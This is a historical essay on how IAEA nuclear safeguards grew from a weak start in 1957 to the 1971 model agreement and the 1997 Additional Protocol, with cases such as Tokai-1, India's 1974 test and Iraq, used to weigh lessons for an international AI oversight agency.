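A country could hold 5 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or 125 kg enriched to 4%, without safeguards. If it held more than that, up to five times as much, it had to send one routine report a year and received no routine visits.

The number of inspections depended on how much plutonium or highly enriched uranium a reactor could use or produce in a year. Reactors handling up to 1 kg received none. Those handling between 1 and 5 kg could receive one visit a year, and each further 5 kg added one more, up to six visits for 25 to 30 kg. The aim was to keep the possible measurement error between visits below 0.2 kg, or 4% of the 5 kg passing through a reactor in that time. The Statute provided for access at all times, but these reactors could receive at most six visits a year. Buchler, of the IAEA, describes the choice as one between resident inspectors and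 a fixed number of visits.

In June 1961 the Board added rules on inspectors' conduct, which Fischer calls the Inspectors' Document. They let each government reject any individual inspector, a right the 1971 model kept. The IAEA had to give at least a week's notice of a routine inspection, with the inspectors' names and the items they would check. The host government chose the inspectors' points of entry and routes, and its officials could accompany them. Inspectors had to be full-time IAEA staff whose appointment the Board had approved.

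None of this applied to Tokai-1, whose heat output was nearly six times the limit. Even if Britain and Japan had asked for inspection, the IAEA would have had no agreed procedures for a reactor of that size. The limit excluded the reactors that made the most plutonium.

In 1962, inspectors visited the Norwegian reactor NORA and checked its design. NORA ran at almost zero power and so made hardly any plutonium. It was a joint project of the IAEA and Norway, and their agreement, *The texts of the instruments relating to a project for a joint agency-norwegian program...* (1961), had an annex on safeguards. Also in 1962, the IAEA concluded agreements for research reactors in Pakistan, Yugoslavia and the Congo, and arranged to practise inspections on the four American reactors.

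When no government requested safeguards on a transfer, the IAEA could only record it. In 1962 and 1963, Israel and South Africa jointly notified the agency of deliveries to Israel totaling ten tons of uranium oxide. Israel had promised to use the material peacefully, but the two governments did not place it under safeguards, so inspectors could not check whether it did.

### Large reactors, 1964

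The 1961 rules included a general review after two years. In February 1963, almost exactly on time, the Board agreed without a dissenting vote to extend the rules to reactors of any size. In June the Soviet Union changed sides and voted for the new text. The General Conference endorsed it by 57 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, and the Board gave final approval on 26 February 1964. The review date was the nearest thing to a timetable in the IAEA's early rules, but it did not commit the Board to any change. A different vote in 1963 could have left the limit at 100 megawatts.

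For large reactors, the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* (1964) continued the 1961 scale of one additional visit for every 5 kg. If the scale called for more than twelve visits a year, inspectors had access at all times.

A rough calculation shows where that put Tokai-1. According to the IAEA's illustration of the 1961 scale, a power reactor of 100 megawatts thermal that used natural uranium and a graphite core could receive six visits, which corresponds to 25 to 30 kg of plutonium a year. Tokai-1 was of that general type. If production rises in proportion to heat, then:

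- Tokai-1's plutonium: 5.85 × 25 to 30 kg = about 146 to 176 kg a year
- visits on the extended scale: 30 to 36 a year

That is far more than twelve, so the rules allowed inspectors access at all times. For this type of reactor, the threshold for such access was between 200 and 240 megawatts thermal. Inspectors thus regained the access to large power stations that the Statute had provided for in 1957, while small research reactors still received a handful of visits. Japan could still reject individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the rest. An AI agency could use a similar scale for data centres, based on computing capacity instead of plutonium.

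For large reactors, the 1964 text also extended safeguards to every later generation of material. The 1961 rules covered the plutonium that a reactor made, but if another reactor used that plutonium as fuel, anything newly made there could escape safeguards. The 1964 rules also applied when a large reactor was not itself under safeguards but burned some fuel that was. If 20% of the fissionable material in the reactor was under safeguards, safeguards applied to at least 20% of the plutonium it produced. If the share was above 30%, they applied to all of it.

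The IAEA could use these calculations at Tokai-1 only after a request for safeguards, and the supplier, the buyer and the IAEA all had to agree. On 23 September 1963, Japan, the United States and the IAEA signed an agreement that put all American-supplied plants and fuel in Japan under IAEA safeguards, including two large reactors and eleven smaller reactors and test assemblies. That month, Britain and Japan told the IAEA that they would do the same for British-supplied plants, which meant Tokai-1, due to start up in 1965.

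By 30 June 1964 the IAEA had agreements with 11 states covering 36 reactors. Five years earlier it had one.

### Following the fuel, 1965 to 1968

A second group under Randers then rewrote the whole system in plainer language. The Board provisionally approved it in a resolution of 25 February 1965, reproduced in the IAEA's *Safeguards* (1965). Nobody voted against, and only South Africa and Switzerland abstained. Final approval came on 28 September 1965, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System (1965)*, though Fischer dates the system to June in one passage. Willrich, writing on the law of safeguards, says the Conference "noted" the new system, while Fischer says the Conference endorsed it unanimously. By then the Board made the decisions and the Conference mainly supported them.

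The Board extended the system again in 1966 to cover reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel and separate the plutonium. In June 1968 it added the plants that convert nuclear material and make it into fuel (IAEA 1968). The system still did not cover enrichment plants. For Tokai-1, these additions meant that the IAEA now had rules for checking the reactor's spent fuel at a reprocessing plant, if the states concerned had agreed to that.

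Inspectors tested the reprocessing rules in August and September 1967 at West Valley in New York State, where a plant was processing ten tons of spent fuel from the Yankee power station. Ten inspectors took part, only two fewer than the total number of safeguards professionals planned in 1957, and for the first time they stayed at the site throughout. Less than 0.3% of the material was unaccounted for. If that figure refers to the uranium, up to 30 kg was missing from the accounts. This was not enough for a bomb because the uranium was only slightly enriched, but the same percentage unaccounted for at a large plant separating plutonium would be serious.

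By 30 June 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32 states. They covered 68 research reactors, 10 power reactors, 2 pilot reprocessing plants and 2 other fuel plants, 82 facilities in all. Japan had by far the most facilities. The European sites included two power reactors in Spain, but the IAEA inspected almost nothing in the six countries of the European Community, which had their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom. The safeguards budget grew from $354,000 in 1965 to $1,272,000 in 1970. The IAEA did not hold its first training course for inspectors until 1969.

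These agreements covered particular plants and shipments, so a country could run a reactor that the IAEA inspected next to one of its own that the IAEA had never seen, without breaking any rule. Coverage grew from 1 facility in 1959 to 82 in 1970, but the IAEA still could not determine whether a given country was using any of its nuclear material for weapons.

### Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

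Governments opened the NPT for signature in 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. Article III obliges every non-nuclear-weapon state that joins to accept safeguards. In the wording that the IAEA repeats in its agreement with Iran, they apply to "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" within the state's territory or under its control anywhere. ("Source" material is mainly natural uranium, and "special fissionable" material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.)

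Before the NPT, each supplier and buyer decided whether to ask for safeguards on each deal. A state that joined the treaty consented once, for everything it had and everything it would later acquire. It still had to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA, but the treaty set deadlines. States that had ratified by 5 March 1970 had to start negotiating within 180 days, by 1 September 1970, and finish within eighteen months of starting. The IAEA had never had such deadlines before, and they came from outside its Statute.

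Article III also contains the export rule on which Belfield models his chip agreement. The rule covers nuclear material and equipment specially designed to process it, but requires safeguards only on the material involved. A country that refused to join the treaty could therefore still face IAEA inspections if it wanted to import, though only at the plants concerned.

Until a state had its own NPT agreement in force, its older agreements continued.

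### Drafting the 1971 model

The IAEA's staff began preparing before the treaty took effect. From 1967 they worked with outside experts on how to account for material across a country's whole industry. This work produced the material balance areas that inspectors' bookkeeping still depends on. The staff also held a "dry run" negotiation with Finland, which had ratified in February 1969 and wanted to be first.

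On 6 April 1970 the Board set up a committee open to all members. Thirty-one governments sent comments on the staff's draft, and 48 took part in the meetings, which began on 12 June. The first chairman was Kurt Waldheim of Austria, later UN Secretary-General. He soon left for another post, and a Hungarian scientist, Bruno Straub, took over. Some NATO governments had doubts about giving a communist country such a sensitive job, but Fischer thinks Straub did the job outstandingly well.

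The disagreements had changed since 1960. The United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe wanted extensive access for inspectors. The industrial countries without nuclear weapons, above all West Germany, its Euratom partners and Japan, wanted to limit it. They would receive inspectors, while the nuclear-weapon states that competed with their industries were exempt.

The side that wanted to limit safeguards won on several points. Safeguards would apply only to nuclear material, whereas the 1965 rules had also covered plants and equipment. In routine inspections, IAEA staff would go only to agreed "strategic points" in each plant. Every state would keep its own accounting system, and the IAEA would check that system's findings. Uranium-exporting countries secured an exemption from inspection for uranium concentrate, though states had to report exports.

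The other side also won points that later proved important. Japan had proposed that the IAEA check only whether a state was operating its control system, but the final text lets inspectors make their own measurements and observations. If the state agrees, or if the Board decides that access is urgent and essential, the IAEA can also carry out a "special inspection", with no fixed limits on where inspectors may go. The model's opening paragraphs give the IAEA the "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all the material in a state's peaceful activities. A state that hides material therefore breaks its agreement, even though routine inspections normally went only to places it had declared.

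The committee produced 116 paragraphs in about nine months, finishing on 10 March 1971, and the Board approved them the following month. Only France entered a reservation, over how members would share the costs, and later withdrew it. The members agreed to keep paying for safeguards from the regular budget and to limit poorer countries' share of the costs.

### Finland, and Tokai-1 again

Finland's agreement took effect on 9 February 1972, three weeks before the treaty's deadline. Under the older rules, the IAEA had been responsible in Finland for a research reactor. The new agreement made it responsible for all nuclear material in the country, including any that future power stations would use. Finland was then the only country to which the IAEA's model for general inspection applied. About 28 other agreements were still in negotiation, based on the IAEA's count of 29 in all by the middle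 of 1971.

Japan had signed the NPT but refused to ratify it until it knew what terms it would get, and it wanted terms as good as Euratom's. It ratified in June 1976, and the new rules did not apply at Tokai-1 until its agreement took effect on 2 December 1977, more than twenty years after the Statute. Under the older rules, inspectors could have had access to the plant at all times, while the new ones limited routine visits to agreed "strategic points". In exchange, the IAEA could follow plutonium from Tokai-1 to any peaceful site in Japan without asking for a new agreement. Fischer points out that the model agreement defines strategic points broadly enough to include every place the IAEA needs, so inspectors may have lost less access in practice than on paper.

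### The steps from 1957 to 1972

| Date | Instrument | What the IAEA could inspect | Whose consent it needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1957 | Statute, Articles II, III.A.5 and XII | Its own projects and anything states asked it to inspect; in practice, nothing | The state receiving help, or the states making the request |
| January 1959 | Decision on JRR-3 | One Japanese research reactor and its fuel | Japan, Canada and a Board majority (16 to 2) |
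| January 1961 | First general rules | Reactors under 100 megawatts thermal and their material, above the exempt amounts | The Board for the rules; each state for its own sites and for each inspector |
| February 1964 | Extension to large reactors | Reactors of any size, with access at all times to the largest | As in 1961; supplier and buyer where the IAEA took over their safeguards |
| September 1965 | Revised system | Reactors of any size; reprocessing plants from 1966, conversion and fuel plants from 1968 | As in 1964 |
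| March 1970 | NPT, Article III | Nothing new until agreements followed | Each non-nuclear-weapon state, once, by joining |
| April 1971 | Model comprehensive safeguards agreement | All material in peaceful activities, with routine visits to agreed points | The Board for the model; each state for its own agreement |
| February 1972 | Agreement with Finland | All peaceful nuclear material in Finland | Finland and the Board |

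## Historians' explanations: whether the modest start caused the later powers

The IAEA's growth between 1957 and 1971 doesn't by itself show that its modest start produced its later powers. One explanation is that the agency earned governments' trust. Another is that it gained its powers because of outside events, above all an agreement between the superpowers. There is also evidence that nobody planned the outcome. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different advice for the founders of an AI agency. They can begin modestly and be patient if trust was the main cause, but if outside events mattered more, a modest agency might never gain stronger powers because similar events might not happen.

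### Trust and the dual mandate

Roehrlich gives the fullest version of the trust argument in her book *Inspectors for Peace* (2022). She argues that the IAEA's dual mandate, to spread nuclear technology and prevent its military use, helped the agency succeed, though critics call it contradictory. Developing countries criticised inspection as discriminatory but joined for the reactors, isotopes and fellowships. Their membership made safeguards look like more than the policy of a superpower "cartel". Promoting nuclear technology also gave scientists and diplomats from hostile countries a reason to keep meeting during crises.

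In *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024), the historian Akira Kurosaki objects that Roehrlich's book doesn't show how worried the agency's leaders were about its survival, or that the agency would have lost its place in diplomacy if it had restricted access to nuclear technology. Roehrlich replies that the second point is mostly academic, because the Statute contains both tasks, promoting nuclear technology and guarding against its military use. She adds that she did not try to measure whether the IAEA stopped anyone from getting nuclear weapons. She claims that the dual mandate kept members in the agency and made it legitimate, which is a narrower claim than that a modest start made it a strong inspector.

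A dual mandate is also different from a weak start. The powerful authority that American planners designed in 1946 would have promoted peaceful uses of nuclear energy too. An AI agency could likewise inspect data centres and give its members computing power or medical AI systems from the first day. Roehrlich's argument is a good reason to offer benefits, but not to postpone inspection. The benefits also carry a risk. Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, points out that the book itself accepts that states which received nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons programmes.

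If trust in the agency had grown steadily, opposition to safeguards should have shrunk steadily. The votes in the General Conference don't fit that pattern well:

- In 1960, 19 of the 62 delegations that voted for or against the first safeguards rules opposed them (31%).
- In 1961, 16 of 62 opposed Sigvard Eklund, the West's candidate for Director General (26%). The Soviet delegate, Vassily Emelyanov, walked out and announced that he would not answer Eklund's letters.
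- In 1963, 4 of 61 opposed extending the rules to large reactors (7%).

The vote on Eklund was about a person, not safeguards, so the comparison is rough. Still, opposition seems to have held until the Soviet Union changed its policy in June 1963, and then it collapsed. Soviet allies account for only part of the change. Eleven countries outside the Soviet bloc had probably voted against the rules in 1960, so at least seven of them no longer did so in 1963. Some may have come to trust the agency. Fischer suggests that India, a leading critic, dropped its objections because Canada and the United States were selling it power reactors that the new rules would cover.

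The agency's practical experience is better evidence for a modest start. Fischer writes that applying the rules of 1965 did much to equip the IAEA for its work under the NPT. The Statute came into force 3.6 years after Eisenhower's speech, and the first safeguards rules came 7.1 years after the speech. The NPT gave its earliest members two years in all to begin and finish their agreements. If there had been no agency in 1970, governments would have had to create one first, so the modest start saved perhaps four to seven years. This rough estimate is probably too high, because much of the delay in the 1950s came from arguments over whether to inspect at all, which the NPT would have settled.

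Some of the expertise came from outside the IAEA. Many of the ideas in the 1971 model came from a research centre at Karlsruhe in West Germany, a country where the IAEA had inspected almost nothing.

### An agreement between the superpowers

By 1961, after four years, the IAEA had produced no results in any of the three main roles Eisenhower had foreseen for it, according to Fischer. It was meant to supply nuclear material, guard against military use and promote nuclear power. To some observers it seemed an elaborate way of meeting rather low-priority needs of developing countries. The Board had held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for its safeguards division. Soviet representatives called safeguards a spider's web that capitalists had designed to throttle the progress of poorer countries.

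Two years later Emelyanov told a startled Board that the Soviet Union had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer gives some weight to the thaw that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and to Moscow's bitter experience of having helped China towards a bomb before the two countries fell out. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whom Fischer calls an unreliable witness, later claimed that a prototype bomb was already packed when Moscow cancelled the delivery. But Fischer has no doubt that the underlying cause was concern about West Germany's growing nuclear programme. These causes had little to do with how well the IAEA was doing its job.

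China's first nuclear test, often given as a cause of the change, took place in October 1964, sixteen months after the Soviet reversal. It can explain the urgency of the treaty negotiations that followed, though. France had tested a bomb in 1960, there were rumours that Israel would be next, and President Kennedy had spoken of 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by the mid-1970s.

The NPT came out of this alarm. Ireland had formally proposed such a treaty in 1958, and diplomats negotiated it in Geneva at a disarmament committee of eighteen nations. The IAEA stayed out of the negotiations because the subject was political. According to Reyes, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to the other governments as a fait accompli, and he thinks Roehrlich's book should have made more of this. Roehrlich's position is fairly close to his, since she told her reviewers that the IAEA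 was only ever as strong as its members were willing to make it.

The superpowers still had to choose an inspector, and the modest start probably did matter to that choice. The most experienced alternative was Euratom, but its members included West Germany, and a Soviet delegate had said that no argument could "cancel the military character" of Euratom. Both superpowers sat on the IAEA's Board. They had joined in 1957 because membership required little of them, and so by 1968 there was an inspectorate that neither regarded as belonging to the other.

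An AI agency that both the United States and China joined, even one with few powers, would have the same advantage. But members don't always give an existing agency the new tasks it could do. In 1958 experts from eight countries proposed an international body to detect secret nuclear tests. The IAEA looked like the obvious choice because it was the only worldwide atomic organisation and its Statute already provided for inspection. Western governments refused because they wanted it to deal only with peaceful activities, the same focus that had made it easy to join. When governments agreed on a complete test ban in 1996, they created a separate organisation to verify it.

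### An unplanned result

At first, Western officials regarded IAEA safeguards as a "holding operation" until governments agreed on disarmament. They expected a larger agreement to replace the inspections rather than build on them. According to Reyes, Roehrlich found that the founders had neither envisioned nor explicitly excluded a worldwide non-proliferation task for the agency.

The IAEA's later powers depended on chance, in the sense that nobody in 1957 could have planned on the developments that led to them. These were a crisis over Cuba that ended without war, a quarrel between Moscow and Beijing, and Soviet fear of a country that the IAEA was not allowed to inspect. In 1961, an adviser would have had good evidence for forecasting that the agency would stay weak. Someone who recommends the same route for AI is therefore counting on a comparable series of events, or on some other pressure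 with the same effect.

Founders can still prepare for opportunities they cannot predict, as the drafters of the IAEA Statute did by letting a state place its whole nuclear programme under safeguards long before any state wanted to.

### The suppliers who went around the agency

The United States, the IAEA's main patron, supplied nuclear material to other countries directly instead of through the agency. According to Fischer, it did so because the IAEA had not managed to develop an effective safeguards system, and because bilateral agreements let the US government choose its own partners, under congressional oversight. So the agency supplied less material partly because it was weak, and this left it with fewer sites to inspect.

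The IAEA's worst setback came in 1958. In May and June, American and Euratom officials initialled agreements to build nuclear power stations with a total capacity of 1,000 megawatts by the end of 1963, and the United States accepted Euratom's inspections as a substitute for the IAEA's. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's American Director General, protested by telegram to Eisenhower. Robert McKinney, the American member of the Board, wired the Secretary of State that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, sided with Cole at a meeting on 6 June, where Cole's supporters warned that other regions might set up their own atomic organisations to escape international inspection. Eisenhower and the State Department went ahead with the agreements despite these objections.

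The IAEA's weakness counted against it here too, because Euratom was already applying a comprehensive system of safeguards when the IAEA had none. But Fischer thinks the most important consideration was perhaps political, because Washington wanted to bind a peaceful West Germany to its neighbours. A stronger IAEA might well have lost out to Euratom anyway. The agreement kept the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also removed any reason for the Soviet Union to support IAEA safeguards, since they would not apply to West Germany.

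Supporters of a modest start can point to the effects of the 1961 rules, which gave Western suppliers a common standard for the first time. Without one, the United States could hardly have handed its own inspections over to the IAEA. Officials in the Kennedy administration spent two years debating whether to persuade or force other countries to accept the change, and generally preferred persuasion. The government then decided to insist on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended agreements except those with Euratom, and Britain did the same. Every American partner except Japan objected strongly at first. They were on friendly terms with the American inspectors, whereas the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country. They gave way because many of their agreements were due for amendment and they still depended on American supplies.

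The modest rules of 1961 therefore helped, but the agency could not have enlarged its coverage without American leverage. That leverage depended on there being few other sellers. Canada lost a uranium sale to France because it insisted on safeguards, and in 1963 South Africa contracted to supply France without them, at a third of the price Canada had quoted. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would face the same difficulty if an important producer of advanced chips stayed outside it.

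The United States accepted Euratom as a competitor to the IAEA when the agency was a year old, and Euratom's exemption was still limiting the agency two decades later. When Euratom's members negotiated their agreement under the NPT, they first wanted the IAEA only to spot-check Euratom's work. The IAEA refused. Under a compromise signed in 1973 and in force from 1977, both organisations inspect, but Euratom's inspectors spend more days at each plant. Japan then negotiated similar terms.

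### Fischer's verdict and Cowen's use of it

Critics of the IAEA model often quote Fischer's statement that for nearly forty years the agency "remained essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race". The statement carries weight because Fischer was an insider and the agency published his book.

The sentence comes from a passage about Eisenhower's original plan. The IAEA was to hold a bank of nuclear material, to which the superpowers would contribute so much that neither could launch a knockout blow. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, while the Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Almost none of it reached the agency. Between 1952 and 1960 the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700 and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. Fischer means that the agency did nothing to slow this growth, not that it failed to slow the spread of weapons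 to other countries. Two pages later he lists the superpowers' cooperation against that spread among Eisenhower's principal achievements.

The economist Tyler Cowen quoted the sentence in May 2023 in *How effective was the IAEA?*, a Marginal Revolution post responding to OpenAI's call for an agency modeled on the IAEA. Cowen did not reject the idea, but he argued that such an agency would need strong bilateral support from the United States, which requires American supremacy in AI. He also quoted Fischer on the bilateral supply agreements and Euratom, and noted that North Korea left the agency when it wanted nuclear weapons. He suggested that the greatest benefit might be a framework in which cooperative countries can defer to American pressure.

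Taken alone, the quotation gives a misleading impression of Fischer's view, but the history of the transfer supports Cowen's main point quite well. American pressure put the agency's inspectors into countries that didn't want them. The Euratom decision complicates Cowen's argument, because the United States used the same strength there to bypass the agency, which shows that bilateral power helped the IAEA only when Washington wanted it to.

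Fischer's sentence matters most for proposals that aim to restrain a race between the United States and China. The IAEA never restrained the two strongest powers, whose weapons were outside its mandate. The IAEA is a better precedent for an agency that would stop dangerous AI from spreading to more countries.

### New nuclear states, and India's test of 1974

Whether the slow start was acceptable depends partly on what happened while the agency was still weak. The table leaves out countries that briefly inherited Soviet weapons. It includes Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal but, most analysts think, had a bomb by the late 1960s.

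| Period | Years | New nuclear-armed states | Per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agency, August 1945 to July 1957 | 11.9 | Soviet Union, Britain | 1.7 |
| Inspection on request, July 1957 to April 1971 | 13.7 | France, China, probably Israel | 2.2 |
| Comprehensive model available, April 1971 to October 2026 | 55.5 | India, South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea | 0.7 |

New nuclear states appeared about three times as often in the agency's weak years as they have since, but the weak start does not explain the whole difference. A stronger IAEA could hardly have stopped China, which had Soviet help and did not join the agency until 1984. France was determined to have a bomb, and nobody seriously proposed IAEA inspection for the countries that already had one. Fischer thinks that each country's view of its own security decided whether it built a bomb, and by the 1990s he counted 40 to 50 countries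 that could have built a simple device. Kennedy forecast 15 to 25 nuclear-armed states by 1975, but there were seven, including Israel and India.

India's case bears more directly on the drawbacks of starting weak. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water (which helps to sustain the chain reaction). India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it called the explosion peaceful. Two IAEA inspectors had arrived in the country the evening before. Reyes recounts that one of them, Dimitri Perricos, learned of the test from the newspapers at his hotel.

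IAEA inspectors could not have prevented India's 1974 nuclear test, because the reactor that made the plutonium was not under the agency's safeguards. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor in 1956, the year before the agency was founded. The agency had adequate legal authority and methods to inspect it, since the 1961 rules covered reactors of its size (40 megawatts of heat), but India and Canada had not requested inspections. The 1971 model agreement didn't apply either, because India refused to join the NPT.

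A strong start in 1957 would have helped only if it had applied to equipment that suppliers had already promised or delivered. An AI agency would face a harder version of this problem. A reactor stays in place, and governments can at least agree later to let inspectors in. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later increase in the agency's powers can recover them.

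### The strong start that failed in 1946

Historians usually cite the Baruch Plan as evidence that the alternative to a modest start was no agency at all. The plan grew out of a report by a committee under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The committee concluded in March 1946 that inspectors could not adequately control atomic programmes run by national governments, so the plan relied on international ownership. Baruch added punishments and a ban on vetoes. The United States would give up its weapons only once the international authority was working.

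Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk, and neither was well placed to compromise. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and in July 1946 the US Congress passed a law that forbade sharing nuclear information, even for industrial purposes, until effective safeguards existed.

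The Baruch Plan's failure is less clear evidence than it first appears, because there was an option between Baruch's authority and no agreement. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that governments report on their nuclear programmes and admit international inspectors. Fischer describes this system as similar to the one the NPT later adopted, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies rejected it as inadequate, and it took nearly 24 years to get a comparable system. The Soviet Union might never have honoured its proposal, so we can't be sure that the West gave up a working agreement. But the episode shows that insisting on the strongest design can also mean losing a weaker one that is on offer.

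*The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001) traces what governments gave up between 1946 and the creation of the IAEA's system. They settled for inspecting national programmes, which the analysts of the 1940s had emphatically rejected. They knew this system was flawed but thought it better than none. It won broad acceptance but, as the analysts had predicted, did not give every government enough assurance. Some governments then took measures of their own, and later reforms brought back parts of the original principles. Ozga's account supports a modest start, since the system did improve, but it improved in response to its failures.

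Roehrlich (spelled Röhrlich in the essay) applies similar reasoning to AI in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. She writes that governments adopted the nuclear controls they were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones, but she warns against treating that history as a blueprint.

Euratom shows that a strong start was possible in the 1950s among a few friendly countries. Its six members accepted inspection of their civilian nuclear industries at once, while the IAEA's much larger membership was still arguing about one Japanese reactor. Belfield expects that an AI agency would probably consist of the United States and its allies. The best reason for the IAEA's weak start was that it brought in a rival. An agency without China would not get that benefit from starting weak, and its members might be able to accept inspection from the beginning.

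### How much one case can prove

The IAEA's history shows that an agency with a modest start can later gain serious powers, but also that a modest start is not sufficient. The agency made slow progress from 1957 to 1963, until the Soviet Union changed its policy. It is much harder to establish whether the modest start was necessary, because that would require knowing what would have happened if governments had founded no agency in 1957, or a stronger one, and then faced the same fears in the 1960s.

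The case also tells us little about how often modest agencies grow, because people cite the IAEA precisely because it did. Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that someone considers two possibilities equally likely at the outset: modest agencies usually gain strong powers (six in ten do), or they rarely do (two in ten). If this person picked one agency at random and found that it had grown, the probability of "usually" would rise from 50% to:

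0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

Now suppose that there are ten modest agencies and that people always cite one that grew, if there is one. The chance of finding at least one such example is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%, if growth is usual, and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, if it is rare. The probability of "usually" then rises only to:

0.9999 ÷ (0.9999 + 0.89) = 53%

An example chosen because it succeeded is almost no evidence of how often agencies that start weak gain powers later. Estimating that would also require counting the agencies that began modestly and stayed weak.

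## The record after 1972: which early limits lasted and which were removed

Critics of a weak start also claim that the limits governments first write into an agency tend to last. The IAEA's record after 1972 tests this claim, because its system then had four important limits. Inspectors mainly checked material that states had declared, at agreed points. Each state had to consent to its own agreement. The five nuclear-weapon states were exempt. Only the UN Security Council could force a state that broke the rules to comply. More than fifty years later, governments have eased the first two limits a good deal but have barely changed the other two.

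### Correct declarations and complete ones

Under the 1971 model, inspectors mostly verified what the state had reported. A declaration is correct if the listed material exists in the stated quantities, and complete if it lists everything it should. A fuel factory's accounts can therefore match its stock exactly while the state hides more uranium elsewhere.

To check completeness, inspectors need evidence from outside the declared sites. Uranium mines are a good example. Say a state's mines produce 300 tonnes in a year, of which it exports 180, sends 100 to a declared processing plant and adds 5 to its stockpile:

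300 − 180 − 100 − 5 = 15 tonnes missing

Under the 1971 model, the IAEA would have learned about the exports and what arrived at the plant but not how much the mines produced, so it could not have made this calculation. Dust from a wall or machine can also contain particles of a material the operator never declared, and satellite images can show undeclared buildings.

None of this can prove that no secret plant exists, so the IAEA concentrates on the routes a state would most likely take. Its staff list the ways each country could obtain enough material for a bomb and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or more than five. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the shorter routes and those that use the most sensitive materials get more frequent and intensive checks.

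### Iraq, 1991

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted the 1971 model. At the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad, inspectors regularly checked the fuel of its declared research reactors and found the accounts in order. In other buildings at the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb. Routine inspections did not cover those buildings because Iraq had declared no nuclear material in them.

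Inspectors discovered the programme because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council asked the IAEA to inspect Iraq, with far wider access than any safeguards agreement provided. In July the Director General reported that Iraq had failed to declare nuclear material, and the Board found Iraq in breach of its agreement. In September inspectors seized documents that showed the extent of the programme.

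Moritz von Knebel writes in *Case Study*, a history of safeguards intended to draw lessons for AI standards, that Iraq was in theory fully compliant by the standards of 1990. Iraq did pass the checks, but it broke the agreement by hiding material. Similarly, an AI agency that visited only registered data centres could find all of them in order while a developer trained a forbidden model at an unregistered one.

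### The repairs, 1992 to 1997

In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to carry out special inspections, which can go beyond the agreed points. It also confirmed that comprehensive agreements cover all the material a state should have declared, whether or not it has done so. Both powers had been in the 1971 model agreement for almost 21 years, but the IAEA had never used a special inspection to look for a secret plant. The Board also asked states to submit the designs of nuclear plants as soon as a government decided to build. Since 1976, states had needed to submit them only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

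The first serious test came in North Korea, where inspectors had found inconsistencies in the country's declaration that suggested it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the NPT. In April the Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions until after its first nuclear test, in 2006. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994 and ended all remaining cooperation with inspectors in April 2009.

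The completeness check had worked, since inspectors detected that something was missing. But the right to a special inspection was of little use when the state refused and the Security Council did not force it to comply.

The IAEA gained experience with the same problem in two other countries. After its revolution, Romania declared in 1992 that it had once separated 150 milligrams of plutonium, a tiny fraction of the amount needed for a bomb. South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons, and the IAEA had to verify that the whole programme was over, which nobody had done before.

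The IAEA's staff then drew up a reform plan called "Programme 93+2", because it was to start in 1993 and take two years. The work took four years, and the staff split the plan into two parts because they found that they could make some changes under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. The first part, which von Knebel dates to 1996, included environmental sampling, unannounced inspections at key points in declared plants, and remote monitoring.

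The second part was the Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must provide information about its whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, and about related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. The state also agrees to accept the inspectors the IAEA designates and to give them visas valid for at least a year. Away from nuclear sites and other places a state has to declare, inspectors are mostly limited to taking environmental samples, and sampling over a wide area needs the Board's approval. Von Knebel's statement that the Protocol lets the IAEA visit any facility, declared or not, is therefore a little too broad.

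The 1971 model already covered all nuclear material, so the IAEA could begin sampling for undeclared material without asking each state to sign anything new. The remaining fixes required new consent from states and are still incomplete.

### Who has accepted the Protocol

According to the IAEA, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, and 47 other states with safeguards agreements did not. Six of the 144, the five nuclear-weapon states and India, have versions that differ significantly from the model (NTI 2021). The other 138 are among the 183 states with comprehensive agreements, which leaves 45 of those states without a Protocol in force. The other two of the 47 are Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT.

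The number is growing slowly. It stood at 132 states with comprehensive agreements in April 2022, and six more joined in a little over three years. At that pace the last of the 45 would join around 2049, more than half a century after the Board approved the text, and some may never join.

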